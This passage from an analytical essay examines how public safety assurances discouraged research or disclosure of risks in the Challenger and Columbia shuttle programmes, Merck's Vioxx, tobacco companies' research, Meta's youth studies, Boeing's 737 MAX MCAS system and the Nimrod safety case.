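The day before the launch, engineers warned that the cold might affect the seals, but they could not prove that flying was unsafe. The launch procedure required data, and their concern was not enough to stop the countdown. The official risk estimate may have contributed to this, because managers who believed that a shuttle would fail once in 100,000 flights had some reason to demand proof of danger. They might have demanded proof of safety instead if they had believed the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

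In Vaughan's account, NASA's public assurances influenced its engineers indirectly, through budgets and launch dates. She traced the pressure on engineers to top officials, who had promoted the shuttle as a commercial vehicle that would fly often and cheaply. An engineer examining a damaged seal could therefore be affected by the assurances without thinking about what NASA had told the public. Vaughan also argued that NASA could blame middle managers and carry on, but that the programme could not have survived "public awareness that the technology was as risky as it really was".

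### Columbia and the "operational" shuttle

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the heat shield on the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, to which Vaughan contributed, concluded that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted damaged O-rings.

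NASA had described the shuttle as operational since 1982, after only four test flights. The board listed this description among the organisational causes of the accident because it considered the shuttle still under development. This claim about the product could plausibly have affected how NASA treated foam loss. Engineers testing an experimental vehicle would want to know why foam was coming off at all, whereas on a vehicle in routine service, the maintenance crew would simply replace a damaged tile before the next launch. Youngblood and Dezfuli argue that engineers can make a new vehicle safer by investigating every surprise, including harmless ones, and that NASA's procedures before both accidents failed to reveal what the earlier anomalies meant.

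But NASA also treated foam as normal after its official view of the risk had become much more realistic. Two years before the accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) reported in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that numerical methods were gaining acceptance at the agency. People could therefore get used to a warning sign without believing that the shuttle was nearly perfect.

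Records from the four test flights could show whether calling the shuttle "operational" made a difference. If engineers investigated foam damage more thoroughly before 1982 than afterwards, with similar staff and time, the new status probably lowered the priority of foam damage. If someone closed a report on the grounds that the shuttle was now in routine service, that would be stronger evidence. The board also pointed to a simpler cause. The shuttle programme manager was responsible for safety, cost and launch dates, and so had reason to treat foam as routine whatever NASA called the vehicle.

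## Studies not run or kept at a distance: Vioxx and tobacco

The argument over the painkiller Vioxx is largely about a study that was never run. In March 2000 Merck, the American drug company that made Vioxx, learned that patients taking it had suffered more heart attacks than patients taking an older drug. Merck considered a trial to investigate this but decided against it. Lawsuits and a congressional inquiry later made many of Merck's internal papers public.

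### What the VIGOR trial found

Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two related enzymes. One contributes to pain and inflammation, while the other protects the stomach lining, so blocking it can cause ulcers and dangerous bleeding. Vioxx, which Merck launched in 1999, blocked only the first enzyme. Merck wanted to prove that Vioxx was easier on the stomach and remove the usual stomach warning from its label.

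In the VIGOR trial, researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen. Berman (2021) explains in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the Vioxx patients took twice the dose the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for osteoarthritis. The researchers set out to count stomach problems. The trial had no standard procedure for collecting cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, although outside experts checked those that doctors reported. It also excluded people who needed aspirin for their hearts, though such people would be common among ordinary users.

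Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems. But according to Karha and Topol, patients taking it were 2.38 times as likely to have a serious cardiovascular event (95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00), so chance was an unlikely explanation. For heart attacks alone, the risk was about five times as high.

Readers of the published article could easily miss this. For stomach problems, the article gave the Vioxx risk divided by the naproxen risk, which was about 0.5. For heart attacks, it gave the naproxen risk divided by the Vioxx risk, which was 0.2. Both figures look favorable to Vioxx, but the second means that the heart attack risk was five times as high with Vioxx as with naproxen.

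VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so its results could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Aspirin protects the heart by making blood less likely to clot, and naproxen has a similar effect on clotting. But naproxen would have had to prevent 58 percent of cardiovascular events and 80 percent of heart attacks to explain the whole difference between the two drugs, more than trials of aspirin had found. An FDA reviewer, Shari Targum, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory.

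Merck had some evidence for its view. It was already testing Vioxx against a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss, and early results showed no extra heart problems. The table includes the final results of the Alzheimer's trials and of APPROVe, a trial in people with a history of bowel polyps.

| Trial | Comparison | Patients | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, 2000 | Naproxen | 8,076 | 2.38 times the risk on Vioxx |
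| Two Alzheimer's trials, 2003 | Placebo | 2,143 | 42 patients on Vioxx, 48 on placebo |
| APPROVe, 2004 | Placebo | 2,586 | 45 patients on Vioxx, 25 on placebo |

### What Merck told doctors

On 27 March 2000, Merck announced that patients on naproxen had suffered fewer clots and attributed this to naproxen's effect on the blood. Green points out in *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Pharmaceutical Ethics* that the announcement did not mention the possibility that Vioxx caused clots. In April the company issued a second press release confirming the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", a claim it now had to defend.

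In February 2001 a committee of FDA advisers voted that doctors should be told about the heart results of the VIGOR trial. The next day Merck told its sales staff not to bring up the committee or the trial. If doctors asked, staff were to show them a card suggesting that patients on Vioxx were much less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on older painkillers. The card left out VIGOR and used trials from before the drug's approval, which FDA scientists considered unsuitable for the purpose. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) takes these instructions from more than 20,000 pages that Merck gave to Congress. Waxman, a Democratic congressman, was preparing colleagues for a hearing, and acknowledged that he could not tell whether other drug companies behaved any better.

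On 22 May 2001 The New York Times reported doubts about Vioxx's effect on the heart. Merck replied with a press release that reaffirmed the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety". In a warning letter that September, the FDA called this claim "simply incomprehensible", given the VIGOR results. After long negotiations, Merck added the results to the label in April 2002, with a statement that their significance was unknown.

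### The heart trial Merck considered

In May 2000 Merck's executives rejected a study of Vioxx's cardiovascular risks. *Recall Timeline*, a chronology published by a law firm, quotes the company's objection that "the implied message is not favorable". According to a November 2004 New York Times investigation, the words came from a slide for a meeting of research and marketing executives. The slide listed two other reasons: there was no compelling marketing need for the study, and the results would come too late for what it called the critical period.

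This evidence comes close to showing that an assurance discouraged research. Merck's executives objected to what the study would imply, a month after the company had publicly said that Vioxx was safe for the heart. They put their reasons on a slide while they were deciding, whereas TEPCO's engineers and managers gave theirs after the accident.

The slide also points to a drawback of running a study that the earlier calculation of its value left out. Merck's executives worried about how the study would look before it had found anything. A company can't test a drug on thousands of people in secret, because it has to recruit them and explain the trial's purpose, and today it would usually also have to register the trial publicly. If Merck had started a heart trial, doctors would therefore have concluded that it had doubts about Vioxx, even if the drug later turned out to be harmless.

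The slide alone doesn't show which argument persuaded the executives, and two of its three points concerned sales. A company that had never said anything about heart safety might also have disliked a trial that could frighten its customers. Minutes of the meeting would be more informative, particularly if someone had mentioned the April press release.

### Merck's reply

Merck says it was already running trials that could answer the question. In a briefing for the FDA, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), the company noted that APPROVe began enrolling patients in February 2000, before anyone knew the VIGOR results. APPROVe and the Alzheimer's trials both compared Vioxx with a placebo, which VIGOR had not done. Merck calculated that either set of data would be large enough to reveal a danger as great as the difference in VIGOR.

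The company also says that it decided to study the heart directly, and that it announced this in December 2001. It considered testing Vioxx in patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart, because some researchers thought that reducing inflammation might help these patients. Merck rejected this design because the patients were medically unstable and would all need aspirin, which might hide any harm Vioxx did. It also doubted that the results would apply to ordinary arthritis patients. Instead, it planned to combine the heart results of APPROVe with those of two new cancer trials, covering more than 25,000 people in total.

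Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, was less sympathetic to Merck. He thought a trial in heart patients would have been attractive because Vioxx might have benefited them, and he blamed both Merck and the FDA, which he believed could have ordered one. Merck's objections to the design were reasonable, though, and Green adds that researchers could not ethically give people a drug merely to see whether it harmed them. Merck avoided this problem by choosing patients whom Vioxx might protect from cancer, which suggests that ethics ruled out some designs but not all heart trials.

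Merck's plan was weak because it would take so long. Merck finalised the combined analysis in October 2002, two and a half years after VIGOR, and one of the two new trials did not begin until 2003. APPROVe was small for the purpose and, according to Karha and Topol, excluded anyone with a history of cardiovascular disease, so heart attacks accumulated slowly. A trial with four times as many similar patients would have recorded events about four times as fast. Merck maintained that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. If so, even a large trial would have needed about two years. If Merck had started one in mid-2000, it could plausibly have had a clear answer by the end of 2002 or during 2003, a year or two before it withdrew Vioxx.

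Merck had an earlier hint from the Alzheimer's trials, where it knew by June 2003 that the risk had changed over time. In the first 18 months, 16 patients on Vioxx and 32 on placebo had cardiovascular events. After that, 26 on Vioxx and 16 on placebo did. If the relative risk had been constant, a change this large would have occurred by chance only about once in a hundred trials. Merck nevertheless attributed the change to chance because the overall rates were equal. That was defensible, since the alternative was that Vioxx first protected people and then harmed them. But a company more worried about its drug might have examined the later data more closely.

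In September 2004, the board monitoring the APPROVe trial stopped it. Cardiovascular events had affected 3.5 percent of patients on Vioxx and 1.9 percent on placebo, or roughly one extra patient for every 64 who took the drug. Merck received the results on 24 September and withdrew Vioxx six days later, although the drug was earning about $2.5 billion a year. By early 2007, nearly 30,000 people had brought claims (Krumholz, Hines and colleagues, 2007, *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*). The speed of the withdrawal counts in Merck's favour. It also fits the idea that assurances discourage people from looking for a danger more than they stop them acting once the danger is clear.

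### Whether Merck's scientists believed it

Merck's board commissioned a former judge, John Martin, to investigate the company's conduct. After 20 months he concluded that its scientists and managers "genuinely believed" the naproxen theory. Merck paid for the investigation, and a securities lawyer not involved in the case told the Los Angeles Times, in *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, that lawyers in Martin's position are "not paid to be impartial". Many of Merck's critics also had an interest in the outcome. Krumholz and his colleagues, for example, had studied the documents while taking part in litigation at plaintiffs' request.

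The private opinions of Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research laboratories, are more revealing. On 9 March 2000, the day he learned the VIGOR results, he emailed colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked, as they had feared. On 25 April he told the board that naproxen's protective effect was the best explanation. In between, he had seen the early Alzheimer's results, which gave him a legitimate reason to change his mind. By then he also had to explain VIGOR to the board. The persuasion experiments suggest that having to do so might by itself have made him more confident, but we can't separate the two influences using one man's emails.

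Belief in the naproxen theory does not excuse everything Merck did. In April 2001 its own analysis of the Alzheimer's trials found a significant increase in deaths among patients taking Vioxx. According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, Merck neither told the FDA promptly nor published the analysis in good time, and the articles on the trials described the drug as "well tolerated". A rule requiring Merck to disclose its findings would have covered this analysis, but not the heart trial, which Merck never ran and so had no findings to disclose.

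Merck denies behaving improperly. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) wrote on the company's behalf that its marketing had given doctors balanced and accurate information about the drug's risks. That statement is difficult to reconcile with the card its representatives used.

### The cigarette companies' promise to investigate

The American cigarette industry made its best-known assurance on 4 January 1954, soon after scientists had produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with tobacco tar. The companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health", and pledged to support research into every aspect of tobacco and health. They set up a committee to fund the research.

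In 1999 the US government sued the main tobacco companies under a law against organised fraud. After a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that they had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld part of the ruling and sent part back, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear further appeals (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*). Kessler's findings are stronger evidence than most accounts of corporate motives because both sides could question witnesses and challenge documents.

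She found that the companies had broken their 1954 promise. The committee paid for much respectable science, but a lot of it had little to do with whether cigarettes caused disease. The industry could therefore point to its spending on science while avoiding the experiments most likely to embarrass it. A promise to do research can fail in this way when the firm also decides what to study.

### Research the companies agreed to avoid

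The government alleged that the companies had agreed not to test the biological effects of smoke in their own laboratories. The evidence includes a 1968 draft in which Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, referred to a "gentleman's agreement" in the industry but suspected that some competitors were increasing their biological research despite it. In 1970 R. J. Reynolds closed a laboratory in North Carolina, nicknamed the Mouse House, where its scientists had been studying the effects of smoke on animals.

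Such an agreement makes sense among rivals who have all given the same assurance. If one cigarette company had shown that smoke caused disease in animals, or had advertised a less harmful cigarette, it would have contradicted what they had all told the public.

Philip Morris did want some of the answers, but without keeping a record of them where an American court could demand it. In 1970, Wakeham recommended buying INBIFO, a research institute in Cologne, because there the company could do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Philip Morris bought it the following year. In his notes, Thomas Osdene, another research executive, described sending documents to Cologne and having important letters sent to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy".

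Philip Morris also stopped some of its research in the United States. In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, two of its scientists in Virginia, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a sign that a drug may be addictive. The company made them withdraw an article they had submitted to a journal, and in 1984 it closed their laboratory. DeNoble later testified that a manager had told him the laboratory was producing information the company did not want, because it could harm Philip Morris in court. At the time, the industry was telling the public that smoking was a habit, not an addiction.

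Philip Morris hid what DeNoble and Mele had found about nicotine by having the article withdrawn. It also closed the laboratory, so it would not learn what their next experiments would have shown, including experiments on chemicals that might replace nicotine.

### Lawyers in charge of science

Kessler gave lawyers much of the blame. She found that they had "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" and checked papers and reports before publication. Lawyers also chose some projects, known as special projects, for their value in lawsuits rather than their scientific interest. Brown & Williamson routed research from its British affiliate through lawyers so that it could claim the reports were confidential legal advice.

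A company facing lawsuits has good reasons to ask lawyers for help, and some of the research they commission is honest preparation for a trial. But a lawyer who selects studies is likely to judge a possible result by how it would sound in court, so an accurate finding that smoking causes cancer would count as a failure of the project. The effect on research is the same as that of the returns clerk's codes on the browned heaters in the earlier example, except that it happens before there are any results to classify.

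The tobacco companies already knew a great deal about the harms of smoking. British tobacco scientists who visited their American colleagues in 1958 reported that almost everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. When the companies later denied these things in public, gaps in their research had not misled them. The case is therefore mainly one of lying, and is weaker evidence that assurances lead sincere people to stop looking for risks. The research agreement and the closed laboratory do show that companies may avoid new findings even when they know the broad truth, because each study creates more documents and witnesses.

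Fear of lawsuits could explain most of the tobacco companies' reluctance to run studies themselves, even without the safety assurance in their 1954 advertisement. The two influences are hard to separate, because a smoker suing for fraud had to show what the company had told people and what it knew at the time. The assurance therefore increased the legal risk of doing internal research, and companies found it harder to withdraw because they might be sued.

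Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, did withdraw its safety assurances. In 1997, as part of a settlement with state governments, it publicly accepted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. The court's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* nine years later did not apply to Liggett, because Kessler had concluded that the company was unlikely to return to fraud. Liggett had little market share to lose, so its example is better evidence of how courts can reward a retraction than of what Philip Morris would have lost by making one.

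### Meta's research on its users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a more recent case. Unlike cigarette companies in the 1950s, it employed many social scientists to study the effects of its products. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked some of their work. According to one 2019 slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The leak made internal research riskier for Meta, since any study could now end up in a newspaper.

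School districts suing Meta describe an earlier study, called Project Mercury, in a court filing that became public in November 2025. In 2020, Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who gave it up for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. According to the filing, Meta then ended the work and told staff that public criticism of the company had influenced participants' answers. One employee warned that keeping the results quiet would look like what tobacco companies did. The plaintiffs also say that Meta later told Congress it could not measure whether its products harmed teenage girls.

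Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. This objection has some merit, because people who give up Facebook know that they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But Meta could have foreseen the problem when it designed the study, and a company that wanted a reliable answer could have tried to improve the method. The best evidence would be messages from before the results came in, because Meta's explanation is more convincing if researchers were already worried about participants' expectations. An objection first raised when the unfavorable results arrived would look more like the dismissals that Rayner described.

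Other allegations concern research that Meta reshaped. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate committee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children using its virtual reality products. According to documents that they and other current and former staff gave to Congress, Meta advised researchers studying sensitive subjects after the Haugen leak to involve lawyers and to avoid words such as "illegal" in their reports. Meta calls these accounts misleading and says that since the start of 2022 it has approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in the division concerned. The number of approved studies does not settle the matter because, as with the heater company's test, it also matters whether the studies could find a problem.

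If the former researchers are right, Meta's lawyers changed what its scientists could ask and write. Kessler found that tobacco lawyers had done the same. The timing suggests that Meta's lawyers were reacting to the leak, and so to the danger of publicity in general. Nobody has yet shown that Meta rejected a study because it would contradict a specific public statement.

Juries and courts have ruled against Meta in 2026, mainly over harm to young users. On 24 March a New Mexico jury decided against the company, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young person's mental health (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, and jurors did not find Meta's chief executive credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta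 appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August the New Mexico court ordered the company to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

The largest case ended later that month, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, as PBS News reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement stopped the trial midway, so that court will not rule on why Meta ended or changed its research.

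## Hazards reclassified to keep a promise: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Nimrod

Boeing ran a test that pointed to a deadly weakness in its 737 MAX, whereas Merck never ran the heart trial that might have contradicted what it had told doctors. Boeing's engineers copied the test result into their documents for years, but it changed little because the company kept the hazard in a class that did not require a safer design. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

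### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Before airlines in the United States can fly a new aircraft model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and judges how serious each failure would be. For large passenger aircraft, the severity classes are roughly as follows.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | How often it may happen |
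|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Sometimes, during the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a smaller margin of safety | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few deaths | About once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

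A hazard's class determines how much analysis and backup equipment a system needs. The class often depends on what engineers assume about pilots, since a fault may be classed as major if the crew corrects it in three seconds but may destroy the aircraft if they take ten.

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve documents on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. By November 2016, four months before it certified the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

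### The promise of no simulator training

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737, and Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It wanted pilots of the previous version, the 737 NG, to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, which the FAA calls Level B training. Simulator training would have cost airlines more and delayed their use of the aircraft, because few MAX simulators existed.

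In December 2011, Boeing backed this promise with money by agreeing to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly both versions interchangeably. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) estimates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. The cost of retracting such a promise is usually hard to measure, but the contract set part of it in advance.

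In July 2014 Boeing announced that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX. Boeing could not keep this promise on its own because the decision belonged to the FAA, which did not reach even a provisional decision until August 2016. The promise was mainly about the cost of training, but it was also partly a safety assurance because it implied that pilots could fly the MAX safely without practising in a simulator.

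Employees brought up the promise when they discussed safety equipment. In a March 2014 email, a senior employee worried that some new alerts for pilots might require more than Level B training, and reminded colleagues, "We told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B". The email does not record a decision about the alerts. The committee also found that cost and the possible need for simulator training contributed to Boeing's decision to leave out synthetic airspeed, a backup that calculates an aircraft's speed from other measurements.

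### A new system described as an old one

The larger engines sat further forward and higher, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the aircraft's nose up. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

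In May 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They recorded in their minutes that emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabiliser. An authorized representative approved the plan. According to an entry in Boeing's compliance database, every new "buzzword" cost the company and its customers money because they had to change manuals and training.

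Boeing denies hiding MCAS and points out that its employees often mentioned the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and called it new. The committee accepts that the FAA received some of this information and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. But the employees recorded in the minutes, at the time, why they preferred that description. They did not mention the Southwest contract there, and a company that had promised nothing might also have wanted to avoid extra scrutiny and training.

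Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that he had never really worried about needing more than Level B training and did not recall MCAS being a concern. But in May 2013 he had emailed senior colleagues a list of significant risks to the programme. The list included the training level and mentioned MCAS as one of the reasons for concern.

### The rating that Boeing did not raise

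In 2012 two Boeing test pilots practised handling a simulated fault in which MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not have. One recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should raise the hazard's rating to catastrophic, since some pilots might not react in time.

Boeing rated the fault as hazardous in a steep turn and as major in normal flight. It declined to upgrade the hazard, rather than downgrading it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that depended on a single sensor.

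Two pilots were too few to show how often crews would react too slowly, but Boeing could have answered the engineer's question by testing more crews. If one crew in 20 reacted too slowly, a test with 50 crews would have had a 92 percent chance of including at least one slow crew. Instead, Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 without changing the conclusion.

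The rating assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already knew, and respond within about four seconds. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times, as it reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). A faulty sensor would also set off several other alarms. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing had not tested how these alarms together would affect a crew.

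The engineer who asked about the rating in 2012 had wondered whether pilots who were trained in MCAS or knew about it would react quickly enough. Boeing later removed MCAS from the flight manual, so most pilots did not know it existed. The company believed the familiar emergency procedure was enough, but its promise of minimal training had removed one of the protections the engineer had in mind.

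### More power and the same sensor

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speeds, in conditions that passenger flights rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds. It also let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6.

Engineers had already asked about the system's weak points. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS could be affected if a single sensor failed. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his adjustments, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Participants in a review meeting decided that Boeing did not need to redesign the system to deal with a faulty sensor.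 Boeing says its experts and pilots had concluded that crews could cope with well-known techniques.

Boeing had built a more cautious version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls. Boeing had not promised airlines short training courses for the tanker, so the comparison fits the idea that the promise influenced the MAX. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the tanker was a different aircraft with different requirements.

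### What the FAA knew

Senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual, on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight. The official agreed, unaware of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

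Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022), a law firm's account of the later securities case, reports that two Boeing employees who dealt with the FAA learned that MCAS now worked at lower speeds. One wrote in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Both understood from internal emails that telling the FAA about more differences "would be a huge threat to that differences training determination". They did not correct the record, and Boeing again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training report.

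This is the strongest evidence in the MAX case that an earlier assurance discouraged disclosure. The FAA had provisionally accepted Level B training because of what the employees told it, and they knew the truth might change its decision. They were protecting a statement about training costs and pilot workload more than a general claim that the MAX was safe. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, so the court did not find that he deliberately deceived anyone.

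Boeing says that it told the FAA about the redesign many times and that FAA staff saw the new version during flight tests, but the international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe it. The FAA had originally planned to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS itself, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing within months of certification. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed or received the documents with the ten-second result. Boeing could find no record that anyone had given these documents to the FAA, and no rule specifically required Boeing to share them.

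Weak regulation explains much of the failure. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found, according to AVweb, that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old models. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) adds that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approved designs.

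The committee blamed both the FAA's deference to Boeing and Boeing's commercial pressures. Its report should be read with some caution, because Democratic staff wrote it and chose which emails to quote from about 600,000 pages of records. The FAA's delegation of oversight to Boeing helps explain why outsiders missed the danger. It does not explain why people at Boeing wanted MCAS to sound less important, but the company's promise to customers gave them a reason to.

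### Between the two crashes

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS activate more than 20 times. In the following days, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser but did not mention MCAS. The FAA later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

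Later that month, Boeing's Safety Review Board concluded that repeated MCAS activation was an "airplane safety issue" that the company had to fix. Its engineers decided to redesign the software but thought the fleet could keep flying in the meantime. The board's conclusion reached the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in mid-November.

Some drafts of a press release Boeing was preparing at the time mentioned the planned software update. Cooley PubCo writes that Muilenburg suggested removing the reference, while ISS's *December 31st Deadline Approaching in $201 Million Boeing SEC Fair Fund* attributes the suggestion to the communications team. The final version, published on 27 November, emphasised possible mistakes by Lion Air's pilots and mechanics and assured passengers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing's share price rose 4.8 percent after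 the announcement.

In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, roughly one every two or three years. The agency let airlines keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, relying on pilots to follow the emergency instructions. In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety described the Lion Air crash to congressional leaders as a "one off". He may not have known of the estimate, but his description was much more reassuring than his agency's analysis.

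In January 2019 Boeing was still defending its decision to leave MCAS out of the manual. It told the FAA that its rationale "remains valid" and that the system did not affect what pilots needed to know. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor fault, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. In April, after Boeing's lawyers had shown him the employee's chat, Muilenburg told analysts that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through certification.

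Boeing's research and its work on a repair began before the press release and continued after it. The release probably affected what airlines and pilots did, since they might have demanded simulator sessions or stopped using the aircraft if they had known that Boeing considered MCAS a safety problem. Boeing would then have had to pay the costs it had been trying to avoid since 2011.

### Penalties and repairs

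In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and Muilenburg $1 million, to settle charges by the US securities regulator that they had negligently misled investors in the November and April statements (SEC, 2022). Neither admitted or denied the findings. Boeing has said that it made "broad and deep changes" after the crashes and improved its oversight of safety.

The SEC's case over the November statement relied on the Safety Review Board's findings, so penalties of this kind could discourage firms from holding such reviews. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to set up a system that would bring safety problems to their attention, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Suits of this kind instead give firms a reason to look for safety problems.

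The criminal case lasted longer. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. In 2024, after a panel blew off a MAX in flight, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Prosecutors then negotiated a $1.1 billion agreement without a guilty plea. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at their request, although he disagreed that this served the public interest. Victims' families took the matter to an appeals court.

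Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount by which MCAS could move the stabiliser as safety issues. Boeing's engineers had raised much the same problems in 2015 and 2016. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, ending its promise that they would not need it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing also improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

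### The Nimrod's safety case

The Nimrod was a British surveillance aircraft that had been in service for more than 30 years when its operators set out to show that it was safe. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel escaped and touched a very hot air pipe.

The Ministry of Defence had recently approved a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators require them in several dangerous industries, and some AI developers have begun to write them for their models. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the Nimrod's safety case, and the defence company QinetiQ gave independent advice.

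The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry and QinetiQ failed to check the work properly.

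The Nimrod safety case expressed far more confidence than the evidence justified. It rated a fuel leak as improbable, meaning that it might happen to one aircraft during its working life, although maintenance records showed about 40 leaks a year across the fleet. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

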